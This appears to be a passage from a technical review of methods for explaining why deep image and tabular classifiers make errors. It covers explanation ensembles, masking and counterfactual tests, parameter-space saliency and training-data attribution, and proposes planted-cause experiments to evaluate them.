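Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, changed the training itself. Their explanation ensemble has ten members and a small extra network, the discriminator, which tries to tell from an attribution which member it came from. In alternate rounds, the discriminator learns to do this better and the members learn to make it harder. The members' loss is

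$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(m_i(x), y\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(D(E_i(x)), i\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $m_i$ is member $i$, $E_i(x)$ is its attribution for input $x$, and $D$ is the discriminator. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on making the attributions alike. The final prediction is the members' average.

The researchers tested six medical and genetic tasks. Their consistency score is higher when a classifier finds it harder to tell apart explanations from models trained with different seeds or example orders. It rose on all six tasks compared with single models. Four of them are shown here:

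| Task | Consistency, single | Consistency, explanation ensemble | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ordinary ensemble | Accuracy, explanation ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant breast tumours | 0.12 | 0.45 | 91.8% | 74.8% | 87.4% |
| High blood sugar (HbA1c) | 0.59 | 0.94 | 83.1% | 83.2% | 72.3% |
| Type of DNA | 0.34 | 0.56 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Biological kingdom | 0.22 | 0.29 | 85.3% | 90.4% | 89.1% |

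The most consistent explanations came with the largest loss of accuracy. On the blood-sugar task, the share of misclassified patients rose from 17% to 28%. Watson and colleagues call the losses slight and worth accepting. For someone investigating errors, though, this means replacing a model that has unstable explanations with one that makes over 50% more errors. The 74.8% accuracy for ordinary ensembles of tumour classifiers also looks odd, because averaging similar networks rarely lowers accuracy so much.

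Much of the explanation ensembles' consistency came from averaging. A single member picked at random from each ensemble was less consistent than the whole ensemble on every task, and less consistent than an ordinary single model on five of the six. Training the members of one ensemble to resemble each other therefore did little to make them resemble the members of another.

Unlike most work in this area, Watson and colleagues also checked faithfulness. One measure, infidelity, compares the change in output that the attributions predict for an altered input with the change that actually occurs. The scores were similarly low for both kinds of model, so the new training hadn't made the explanations noticeably less accurate. But this test only shows how well the ensemble's attributions describe the ensemble. They could score perfectly without explaining why an earlier model misclassified a patient's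 results. The study also used all ten members for every input and didn't check errors separately.

### People as the yardstick

For images, people can provide the standard for judging an explanation. In one method, they outline the object, and the score is the overlap between the outlined region $P$ and the highlighted region $H$, usually computed as $|H \cap P|/|H \cup P|$. In another, they mark a feature, such as a bird's beak, and the score is its distance from the brightest point of the heatmap. In a third, they see two heatmaps and choose the one they prefer.

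Averaging could improve all three for uninteresting reasons. It smooths scattered points into a compact patch, which people may find easier to read. Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle, so if averaging moves the patch towards the centre, it will overlap the object more. A fair test would therefore include a plain central blob and a single network's map blurred to the same smoothness as the average.

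In their 2026 study of AI-generated pictures, Re Depaolini and Hasson found that ensembles matched people's judgements of authenticity better than single networks did. One experiment averaged the predictions of 60 variants trained on different splits of the data. The ensembles also produced a heatmap for each picture, but people's ratings can't show whether the heatmaps highlight what those people had noticed. The study predicted ratings rather than classes, and it did not filter ensemble members by their output.

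Bykov and colleagues' digit experiment comes closer to testing the reason, but its two measures gave very different results for the mean map. Nearly all the positive score lay on the digit, yet the map ranked digit pixels no better than chance.

### When the cause is in the background

When a classifier makes an error, such as mistaking a sledge for a shovel because of the snow, these measures can rate the wrong map higher. In the invented example below, six of ten networks make that mistake, and the attributions explain the margin for "shovel" over "sledge". The last column is the object's share of the total attribution score, ignoring signs.

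| Networks | Snow | Sledge | Margin | Share on the sledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six predicting "shovel" | +2.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 | 29% |
| Four predicting "sledge" | +0.6 | −1.8 | −1.2 | 75% |
| All ten | +1.44 | −1.20 | +0.24 | 45% |

Averaging all ten networks raises the sledge's share of the importance from 29% to 45%, so the map would score better against a human outline. The margin is positive, so the map still explains a wrong answer. But the sledge's share rose because four of the networks recognised it. In the six that made the mistake, the snow mattered far more.

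Keeping only the ensemble members that repeat the error restores the 29%, and the lower human score then counts in the map's favour. But if all ten networks had made the mistake, there would be none to filter out.

Filtering leaves another source of bias. Suppose six members all make the error, and each member's map scores a different patch of background at +1.8 and the object at +0.5. In the mean map, each patch scores only +0.3, so the object is the brightest part. Yet every member relied more on the background than on the object, with one patch contributing more than three times as much. Adding up the scores over the whole background would reveal this, as would looking at the members' maps one by one.

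A human outline is still useful for some errors. If a network confuses a beagle with an English foxhound because of its coat, the cause is on the dog, and a map that highlights the grass is probably wrong. But the analyst usually doesn't know in advance which kind of error it is. It might be better to ask people how the network will respond to a changed picture, such as one with the snow removed. This would test whether the map helps them predict the network's behaviour, rather than whether it matches their own view of the picture.

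### A comparison that would test filtering

Testing whether filtering helps requires separating two effects that the published comparisons mix together: averaging removes differences between individual members, and it brings in members that gave another answer. For each error of the original model, one could compute three maps with the same method, baseline and target:

1. the original model's own map;
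2. the mean over $k$ members that repeat the error;
3. the mean over $k$ members drawn from the whole ensemble.

The difference between the first and second shows the effect of averaging among models that agree on the wrong answer, and the difference between the second and third shows the effect of including models that don't. Both means need the same $k$, because averaging over a larger group gives a smoother map. Repeating the random draws would reduce the influence of chance. Running the same comparison on correct predictions would show whether errors behave differently.

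Deciding which map is best requires errors with a known cause. A good starting point is the set of digits to which Ross and colleagues added a grey patch that was informative only in training. The patch cut test accuracy from 96% to 55%, so it caused roughly nine in ten of the errors. A good explanation of most of these errors should therefore highlight the patch, whereas a person would outline the digit. Scoring every map against both regions would show directly whether maps that agree more closely with people are worse at highlighting the cause.

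The original version of this dataset might leave too little to filter, because nearly every network would learn to rely on the patch. If the patch matched the correct label in only some of the training images, the networks should rely on it to different degrees and disagree more often. If filtering works, the second map should give the patch a larger share of the score than the third, with the biggest difference on images where the vote is nearly even. Ordinary photographs have no planted cue, so the comparison would have to use the original model's response to changes in the highlighted regions.

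## Testing whether the highlighted features caused the error

A high attribution score implies that a feature influenced the output, and one can check this by changing the input. If snow made a network mistake a sledge for a shovel, the network should classify the sledge correctly once the snow is removed. The test works for any ranked list of features, whether the scores come from one model or are averaged over the ensemble members that make the same error, but researchers have mostly applied it to single models.

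### Removing features and running the model again

Suppose a model assigns an input of true class $y$ to the wrong class $w$. The masking test has four steps.

1. Rank the features by their attributions for the margin $z_w - z_y$, starting with the strongest support for the error.
2. Replace the top $k$ features with neutral values, such as blurred pixels or a column's average.
3. Run the model again. Record its new prediction and the change in the margin.
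4. Do the same many times with $k$ features picked at random.

Removing features corrects the error only if the model then predicts $y$. If the model switches to a third class, the removed features did support $w$, but something else still prevents the model from predicting $y$.

The random removals show how much the ranking adds. If $b$ out of $N$ random removals lower the margin at least as much as removing the top-ranked features does, a random ranking would do this well with a probability of about $(b+1)/(N+1)$, which is 4% for 3 out of 99. For a collection of errors, one can compare the shares corrected. If removing the top-ranked features corrects 30% of the errors and random removal corrects 25%, the ranking adds little.

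Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, masked parts of a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 had labelled "killer whale". Their map highlighted a seal and a boat. Masking the seal, which might resemble a killer whale, lowered the probability of "killer whale" but did not change the label. Masking only the most highlighted areas corrected the label, while masking the areas that the map left out made the error worse. They also pasted the highlighted region onto 40 other photographs of great white sharks. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. Pasting in an unrelated region as well would have shown how much of this small rise came from the pasting itself.

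They then ran a larger test with random removal as a control. They trained a ResNet-50 on half of the ImageNet training photographs, took the images it misclassified from the other half, and masked the most highlighted areas outside the labelled object. On average, the probability of the true class rose and that of the wrong class fell, both significantly. Masking the same number of random pixels outside the object had no significant effect on either probability (p = 0.85 and 0.70). But masking scattered pixels hides less recognisable content than masking whole regions, so random regions of the same shape would have been a stricter control. For this test, the paper also doesn't report the size of the changes or how many errors were corrected.

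A feature can contribute to an error even if masking it doesn't correct the prediction. If two features add 1.1 and 0.9 to the wrong class's margin of 2.0, removing either one alone leaves the prediction wrong. The seal may have been such a feature, since masking it moved the probabilities in the right direction. This is a reason to record the margin as well as the label, and to remove groups of features as well as single ones.

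### Why a corrected prediction can mislead

Masked inputs are often unlike anything the model saw in training. A network that has never seen a black rectangle in the snow may respond to the rectangle's edges, in which case the new prediction is little evidence of how the snow affected the original one. In a table, replacing a borrower's income with the average but leaving the debt-to-income ratio unchanged can describe a person who couldn't exist. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) keeps its test images closer to real ones by replacing 1.8% of the pixels at a time with a heavily blurred version. Another check is to apply the same masks to inputs that the model classifies correctly. If many of those predictions become wrong, the masks disrupt the model's predictions in general, and some of the errors they correct are probably corrected by accident.

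Masks also can't separate two properties of the same pixels. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives the example of a snake's body and its scaly texture. Covering one covers the other, so the test can't show which mattered.

The other problem is that some errors are so close to the decision boundary that even random changes often correct them. Suppose there are two classes and masking $k$ random features shifts the margin by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. Random masking then corrects an error of margin $m$ with probability $\Phi(-m/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

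| Margin of the error | Chance that random masking corrects it |
|---|---|
| $0.1\tau$ | 46% |
| $0.5\tau$ | 31% |
| $1\tau$ | 16% |
| $2\tau$ | 2% |

A high correction rate may mean only that most of the errors had small margins. Grouping the errors by margin before comparing the top-ranked features with random ones controls for this.

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) suspected that a filter for toxic comments treated words for religions and other groups as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to the end of three toxic comments lowered their scores from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, below the threshold of 0.5, so the filter passed them. The word probably did matter, but all three comments had started within 0.02 of the threshold. Repeating the experiment with a neutral word would show how easily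 such scores cross it.

Changes too small to see can alter a classifier's prediction for an image, as when a picture of a dog and a cat was classified as an "airliner". An earlier method of explaining errors corrected the prediction by adding such changes, so Zhang and colleagues find its explanations unconvincing.

### Searching for a region that restores the true class

One can also start from an empty picture and look for a small part of the image that the model classifies correctly by itself. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LIMA, which usually divides the image into 49 regions and reveals them one at a time, each time choosing the region that most increases a combined score. The score depends mainly on how closely the visible regions match the true class in the model's internal features and how poorly the rest of the image matches it. To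 save time, LIMA also ranks regions from the other end by collecting the least useful ones.

For a misclassified image, the search is for the point where the true class overtakes the wrong one. Chen and colleagues measured the true class's highest confidence with at most a quarter of the image visible, and averaged this over many errors. The table compares LIMA's better version with the best alternative they tested.

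| Model and errors | Best alternative | LIMA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet photographs | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| ImageBind, ImageNet photographs | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| LanguageBind, ImageNet photographs | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-101, birds | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| LanguageBind, sound recordings | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The first three rows each cover 2,000 errors. They suggest that these models could often recognise the object but misclassified the image because of something else in it. A separate comparison with ImageBind supports this. When Chen and colleagues revealed 1,000 correctly classified and 1,000 misclassified images region by region, sudden drops of more than 0.5 in the model's response were more common in the misclassified images.

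The search uses the true label, runs the model up to about 1,660 times per image, and keeps the best result. With that many attempts, some random sets of regions would also do well. The tests on errors include no random ranking, so we can't tell how much of the confidence comes from the repeated attempts. Lung tissue has only three classes, so a model with no information would have an average confidence of 0.33. The score is also an average confidence, so it doesn't measure what share of the errors the method corrected.

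If a quarter of the picture is enough to restore the right answer, we know only that the misleading part is somewhere in the other three-quarters. Chen and colleagues describe their regions as counterfactual evidence, "not as formally identified causes". They also plot what happens as the search continues to add regions and the wrong class recovers. The regions whose return brings back the error are better candidates for its cause, although adding regions in a different order might point to different ones.

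### Replacing parts with parts from correct images

Zhang and colleagues avoid blank areas by borrowing replacements from other images. Their method is for fine-grained tasks, such as telling apart bird species, where a heatmap that covers the whole bird is of little use. It works on the grid of features in the network's last convolutional layer:

1. Suppress each position in the grid in turn and measure how much the prediction falls.
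2. Take the position with the largest fall, which is the one that contributed most.
3. Search the most important positions of 20 correctly classified images for a replacement that resembles the original feature and raises the probability of the correct class.
4. Make the replacement and run the rest of the network. Repeat until the prediction is right, or give up after 100 replacements.

Comparing the grid before and after gives two maps, one showing the features that supported the wrong class and the other showing those that produced the correct answer. In one example, the network labelled a cactus wren as a *Geococcyx*, or roadrunner. The first map highlighted the bird's head, and the second highlighted the area around its feet. Together, the maps are more specific than a heatmap of the bird, and they explain why the network chose one species over the other.

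The success of step 4 is weak evidence because step 3 selects replacements that favour the correct class, so enough of them should move almost any image into that class. With the usual image size, ResNet-50's last grid has only 49 positions, so 100 replacements would be enough to change all of them. An explanation is specific if changing two positions corrects the error, but not if it takes forty, because most of the grid has then changed. The paper doesn't give a failure rate or compare the chosen positions with random ones. On 500 bird images, the method's maps did better than those of the other methods on standard insertion and deletion tests with ResNet-50, but those tests measure how strongly the highlighted pixels support a class, not what caused an error.

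### Changing the network instead of the input

Parameter-space saliency, the method that Levin and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for the parts of the network that were responsible for an error. For each filter in a convolutional network, it takes the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the filter's weights, $\bar s_k$, and compares it with the filter's usual value:

$$\hat s_k = \frac{\bar s_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

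where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation over a validation set. A high score means that the error depends unusually strongly on that filter. The shark map above shows the pixels that most affect the ten highest-scoring filters.

The researchers tested the scores by switching filters off, a masking test inside the network. Across all the ImageNet validation images that ResNet-50 misclassified, switching off the 100 highest-scoring filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most errors, 12%. Switching off more corrected fewer, because the network needs some of the same filters to recognise the true class. Switching off the lowest-scoring filters did not change average confidence but still corrected a noticeable number of errors, which must have been very close to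 the decision boundary.

They also tested whether correcting one error corrects similar ones. For each of more than 10,000 misclassified images, they adjusted a small set of filters by one step of training on that image alone. Adjusting the 150 highest-scoring filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as adjusting the whole network. They then checked whether each adjustment also corrected the ten most similar errors in a separate test set, judging similarity by which filters had high scores. Adjusting the highest-scoring filters corrected more of these errors than adjusting random or low-scoring ones, though the paper gives the rates only as a graph.

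So some errors share a repairable mechanism. But the similar errors often confuse the same two classes in either direction, such as a Great Pyrenees labelled "kuvasz" and a kuvasz labelled "Great Pyrenees". A repair that only made the network favour "Great Pyrenees" would correct the first kind and worsen the second. The averages combine both kinds. The test also covered only images that were already misclassified, so it can't show how many correct predictions the repair broke.

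Wong and colleagues made a network's internal features easier to test by simplifying the last layer, which combines them into class scores. A standard ResNet-50 uses 2,048 features for each ImageNet class. Their sparse layer used roughly 20 to 30, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. People who saw five of a class's features could pick out the image that the network scored highest for that class 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the standard layer and 33% by guessing. More than 30% of the sparse network's ImageNet errors were reportedly each due to a single internal feature, which is fairly easy to find among so few. However, the sparse network is a new classifier, so an explanation of its errors applies to the original only where both make the same mistake for the same reason.

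Another line of work from this period uses named concepts. Chen and colleagues describe Abid and colleagues' method, conceptual counterfactuals, which measures how particular concepts affect the predictions for misclassified images. It represents each concept as a direction in the network's internal features. An explanation such as "less snow would have corrected this" is easier to act on than a list of filters, but Chen and colleagues question whether ordinary image networks learn such concepts clearly enough for the method to work.

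FaithTrace, the method that Yamauchi and colleagues published in 2026, applies a similar idea to short phrases. It finds the direction $\hat v_t$ in which the network's features would have to move to match phrase $t$ better, and scores the phrase by how fast the predicted class's output $g_c$ rises in that direction:

$$I_c(t) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla_z g_c(z)^\top \hat v_t .$$

Here $z$ is the network's feature vector for the image and $\epsilon$ is a small step. In one example, a network labelled a jay as a little blue heron. Two earlier methods produced generic phrases such as "bird in motion". FaithTrace produced "wetland habitat", which is consistent with the training images, where most of the herons were in wetlands.

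Yamauchi and colleagues tested the phrases on 100 misclassified images for each of five networks. FaithTrace did best on every measure, but one measure was the same slope it uses to choose phrases, so it was almost certain to do best on that one. Another test moved the features a finite distance away from each phrase and measured the fall in confidence. Moving away from randomly chosen candidate phrases caused between 25% and 40% of the fall caused by moving away from FaithTrace's phrases. For the jay, moving away from "bird in motion" had about three-quarters of the effect of moving away from "wetland habitat". The better phrase has more influence, but much of the fall seems to come from disturbing the features at all. The test also doesn't show how often the prediction returned to the true class.

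### Causes in the training data

Some errors have causes that no attribution map of the input can show. If a fifth of the wolves in a training set are labeled "husky", a network may call an ordinary wolf a husky, and a good attribution will highlight the wolf. In a 2020 debugging study by Adebayo and colleagues, attributions barely changed when training labels were wrong, so an analyst who looked only at the maps would have had little reason to suspect the labels.

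Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the cause in the training images themselves. They first score each training example $i$ by how well its gradient agrees with that of the test example $t$:

$$S(i,t) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_t,\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\theta$ the network's weights. A strongly negative score means that another training step on image $i$ would make the network do worse on the test image. They then compute the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image, which gives a map of the parts responsible. For a sheep that a network had labelled "dog", the two most harmful training images were a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep, and a picture with both a dog and a sheep in it. In the second, the map highlighted the dog.

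Ordinary attribution can miss the cause of an error, as an experiment with a planted cause shows. Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The test images had no squares, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The missing square had caused the error, but Grad-CAM could not highlight something absent from the image. The map of the most influential training image did highlight the square.

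Retraining and averaging wouldn't help with such an error. Every network trained on these images would tend to learn to use the square, so many would repeat the mistake, and their maps would all highlight the sheep. Integrated Gradients could give the corner a score if the baseline image contained a red square, but only someone who already suspected the square would choose that baseline.

The quantitative evidence for the method is more limited than these examples suggest. Bacha and George took 50 random test images from CIFAR-10 and 20 helpful training images for each. They kept only some of the pixels in each training image and trained the network on it for one more step. Keeping the highest-scoring 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.08, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. The advantage was statistically significant at every percentage from 10% to 60%. But the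 1,000 pairs of test and training images included only 50 different test images, so the error margins are probably too narrow. More importantly, the experiment used training images that helped the prediction, while explaining an error depends on the harmful ones.

### A planted-cause test for the ensemble procedure

Bacha and George's last experiment is a good basis for testing the ensemble procedure. They trained a small network on images of dogs, ships and automobiles, varying the share of dog images with a coloured patch in the corner from none to all. They then added the patch to test images of ships. The network labelled these ships as dogs more often when more of the training dogs had the patch. This time the cause is present in the misclassified image, so ordinary attribution might find it.

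For an ensemble, the test could run as follows:

1. Plant the patch on some of the training dogs and on no other class. Repeat the whole test with different shares, such as 25%, 50% and 75%.
2. Prepare two copies of every test ship, one with the patch and one without.
3. Train an original model and 60 ensemble members with new starting weights. Before looking at their predictions, put 30 members in a scoring group and hold out the other 30.
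4. Select the ships that the original model recognises without the patch but labels "dog" with it. The patch caused these errors by construction.
5. Divide each image into cells the size of the patch. Rank the cells by the original model's own attributions, by the mean over the error-repeating members of the scoring group, by the mean over the same number of members drawn from the whole scoring group, and at random.
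6. Cover the top-ranked cell with the same neutral colour in every case. Run the original model and the error-repeating members of the held-out group, and count how many now answer "ship".

A 32 by 32 pixel image divides into 64 cells the size of the 4 by 4 patch, so a random ranking puts the patch first 1.6% of the time.

The second copy of each ship, which has no patch, can show when the cover itself makes a masking test fail, which ordinary photographs can't. If a ranking correctly puts the patch first but covering the patch doesn't correct the prediction, the cover must be at fault, because the original model recognises the same ship without the patch. The unpatched copies also show which held-out members mislabel the ship because of the patch. A member that labels the ship "dog" even without the patch repeats the error, possibly for another reason, so results for such members should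 be reported separately.

Training the networks without any patched dogs is a useful control. These networks cannot have learned to associate the patch with a class, so if the ranking still puts it first, the ranking may simply favour conspicuous squares.

The test also needs enough errors to detect a difference between rankings. If one ranking corrects 50% of the errors, another corrects 40%, and their results differ on 30%, a standard paired test needs about 230 errors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those errors shouldn't all come from one original model, which might be unusual. Each of the 61 networks can be used as the original in turn, but the analysis then has to allow for correlation between results that share a network or an image.

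### Which question each check answers

Checking the original model shows why that particular model erred. The ensemble mean could do better here than the model's own attributions if those are noisy, but there is reason to use it for this question only if it corrects more of the original model's errors than they do.

Testing the highlighted features on held-out ensemble members shows what in the input misleads models of this kind. These members have to be separate from the ones that supplied the scores, because the mean score reflects the quirks of every network that contributed to it and would look better on those networks than on new ones. They also have to repeat the error, or there would be nothing to correct, so the result applies only to retrained models that make the mistake.

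The six credit models that wrongly predicted default show how the two checks can disagree. Three relied on the change of address and three on income. Assuming that removing a feature removes exactly its score, their log-odds of default would change like this:

| Removed | Address members | Income members |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Change of address | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| Income | +2.2 | −0.2 |
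| Both | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The mean over the six members ranks the change of address first. If the bank's own model is an income member, the mean fails the first check, because removing the address leaves the model's error in place, while removing the feature ranked first by the model's own attributions corrects it. Among held-out members with the same mix, removing the address would correct the error in half. That is a valid finding about models of this kind, but the errors in the other half still need an explanation.

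A version of the experiment with two planted patches would test this situation. If half of the training dogs carry one patch and half carry the other, and the test ships carry both, some networks may rely more on the first patch and others on the second. Removing each patch from the ships in turn would show which patch each network relies on more. One could then check whether clustering the networks' attributions recovers the same groups.

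If selecting the members that repeat the error helps, altering the features highlighted by their mean importance should correct more held-out errors than altering those highlighted by the mean importance of members drawn from the whole scoring group.

One can also check the second question without masks by removing the patches from the training images of dogs, retraining, and counting how many of the new networks still mistake the patched ships for dogs. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it tests the cause in the training data, where it arose. Adding female doctors and male nurses to the training images was a similar test for the network that confused doctors with nurses.
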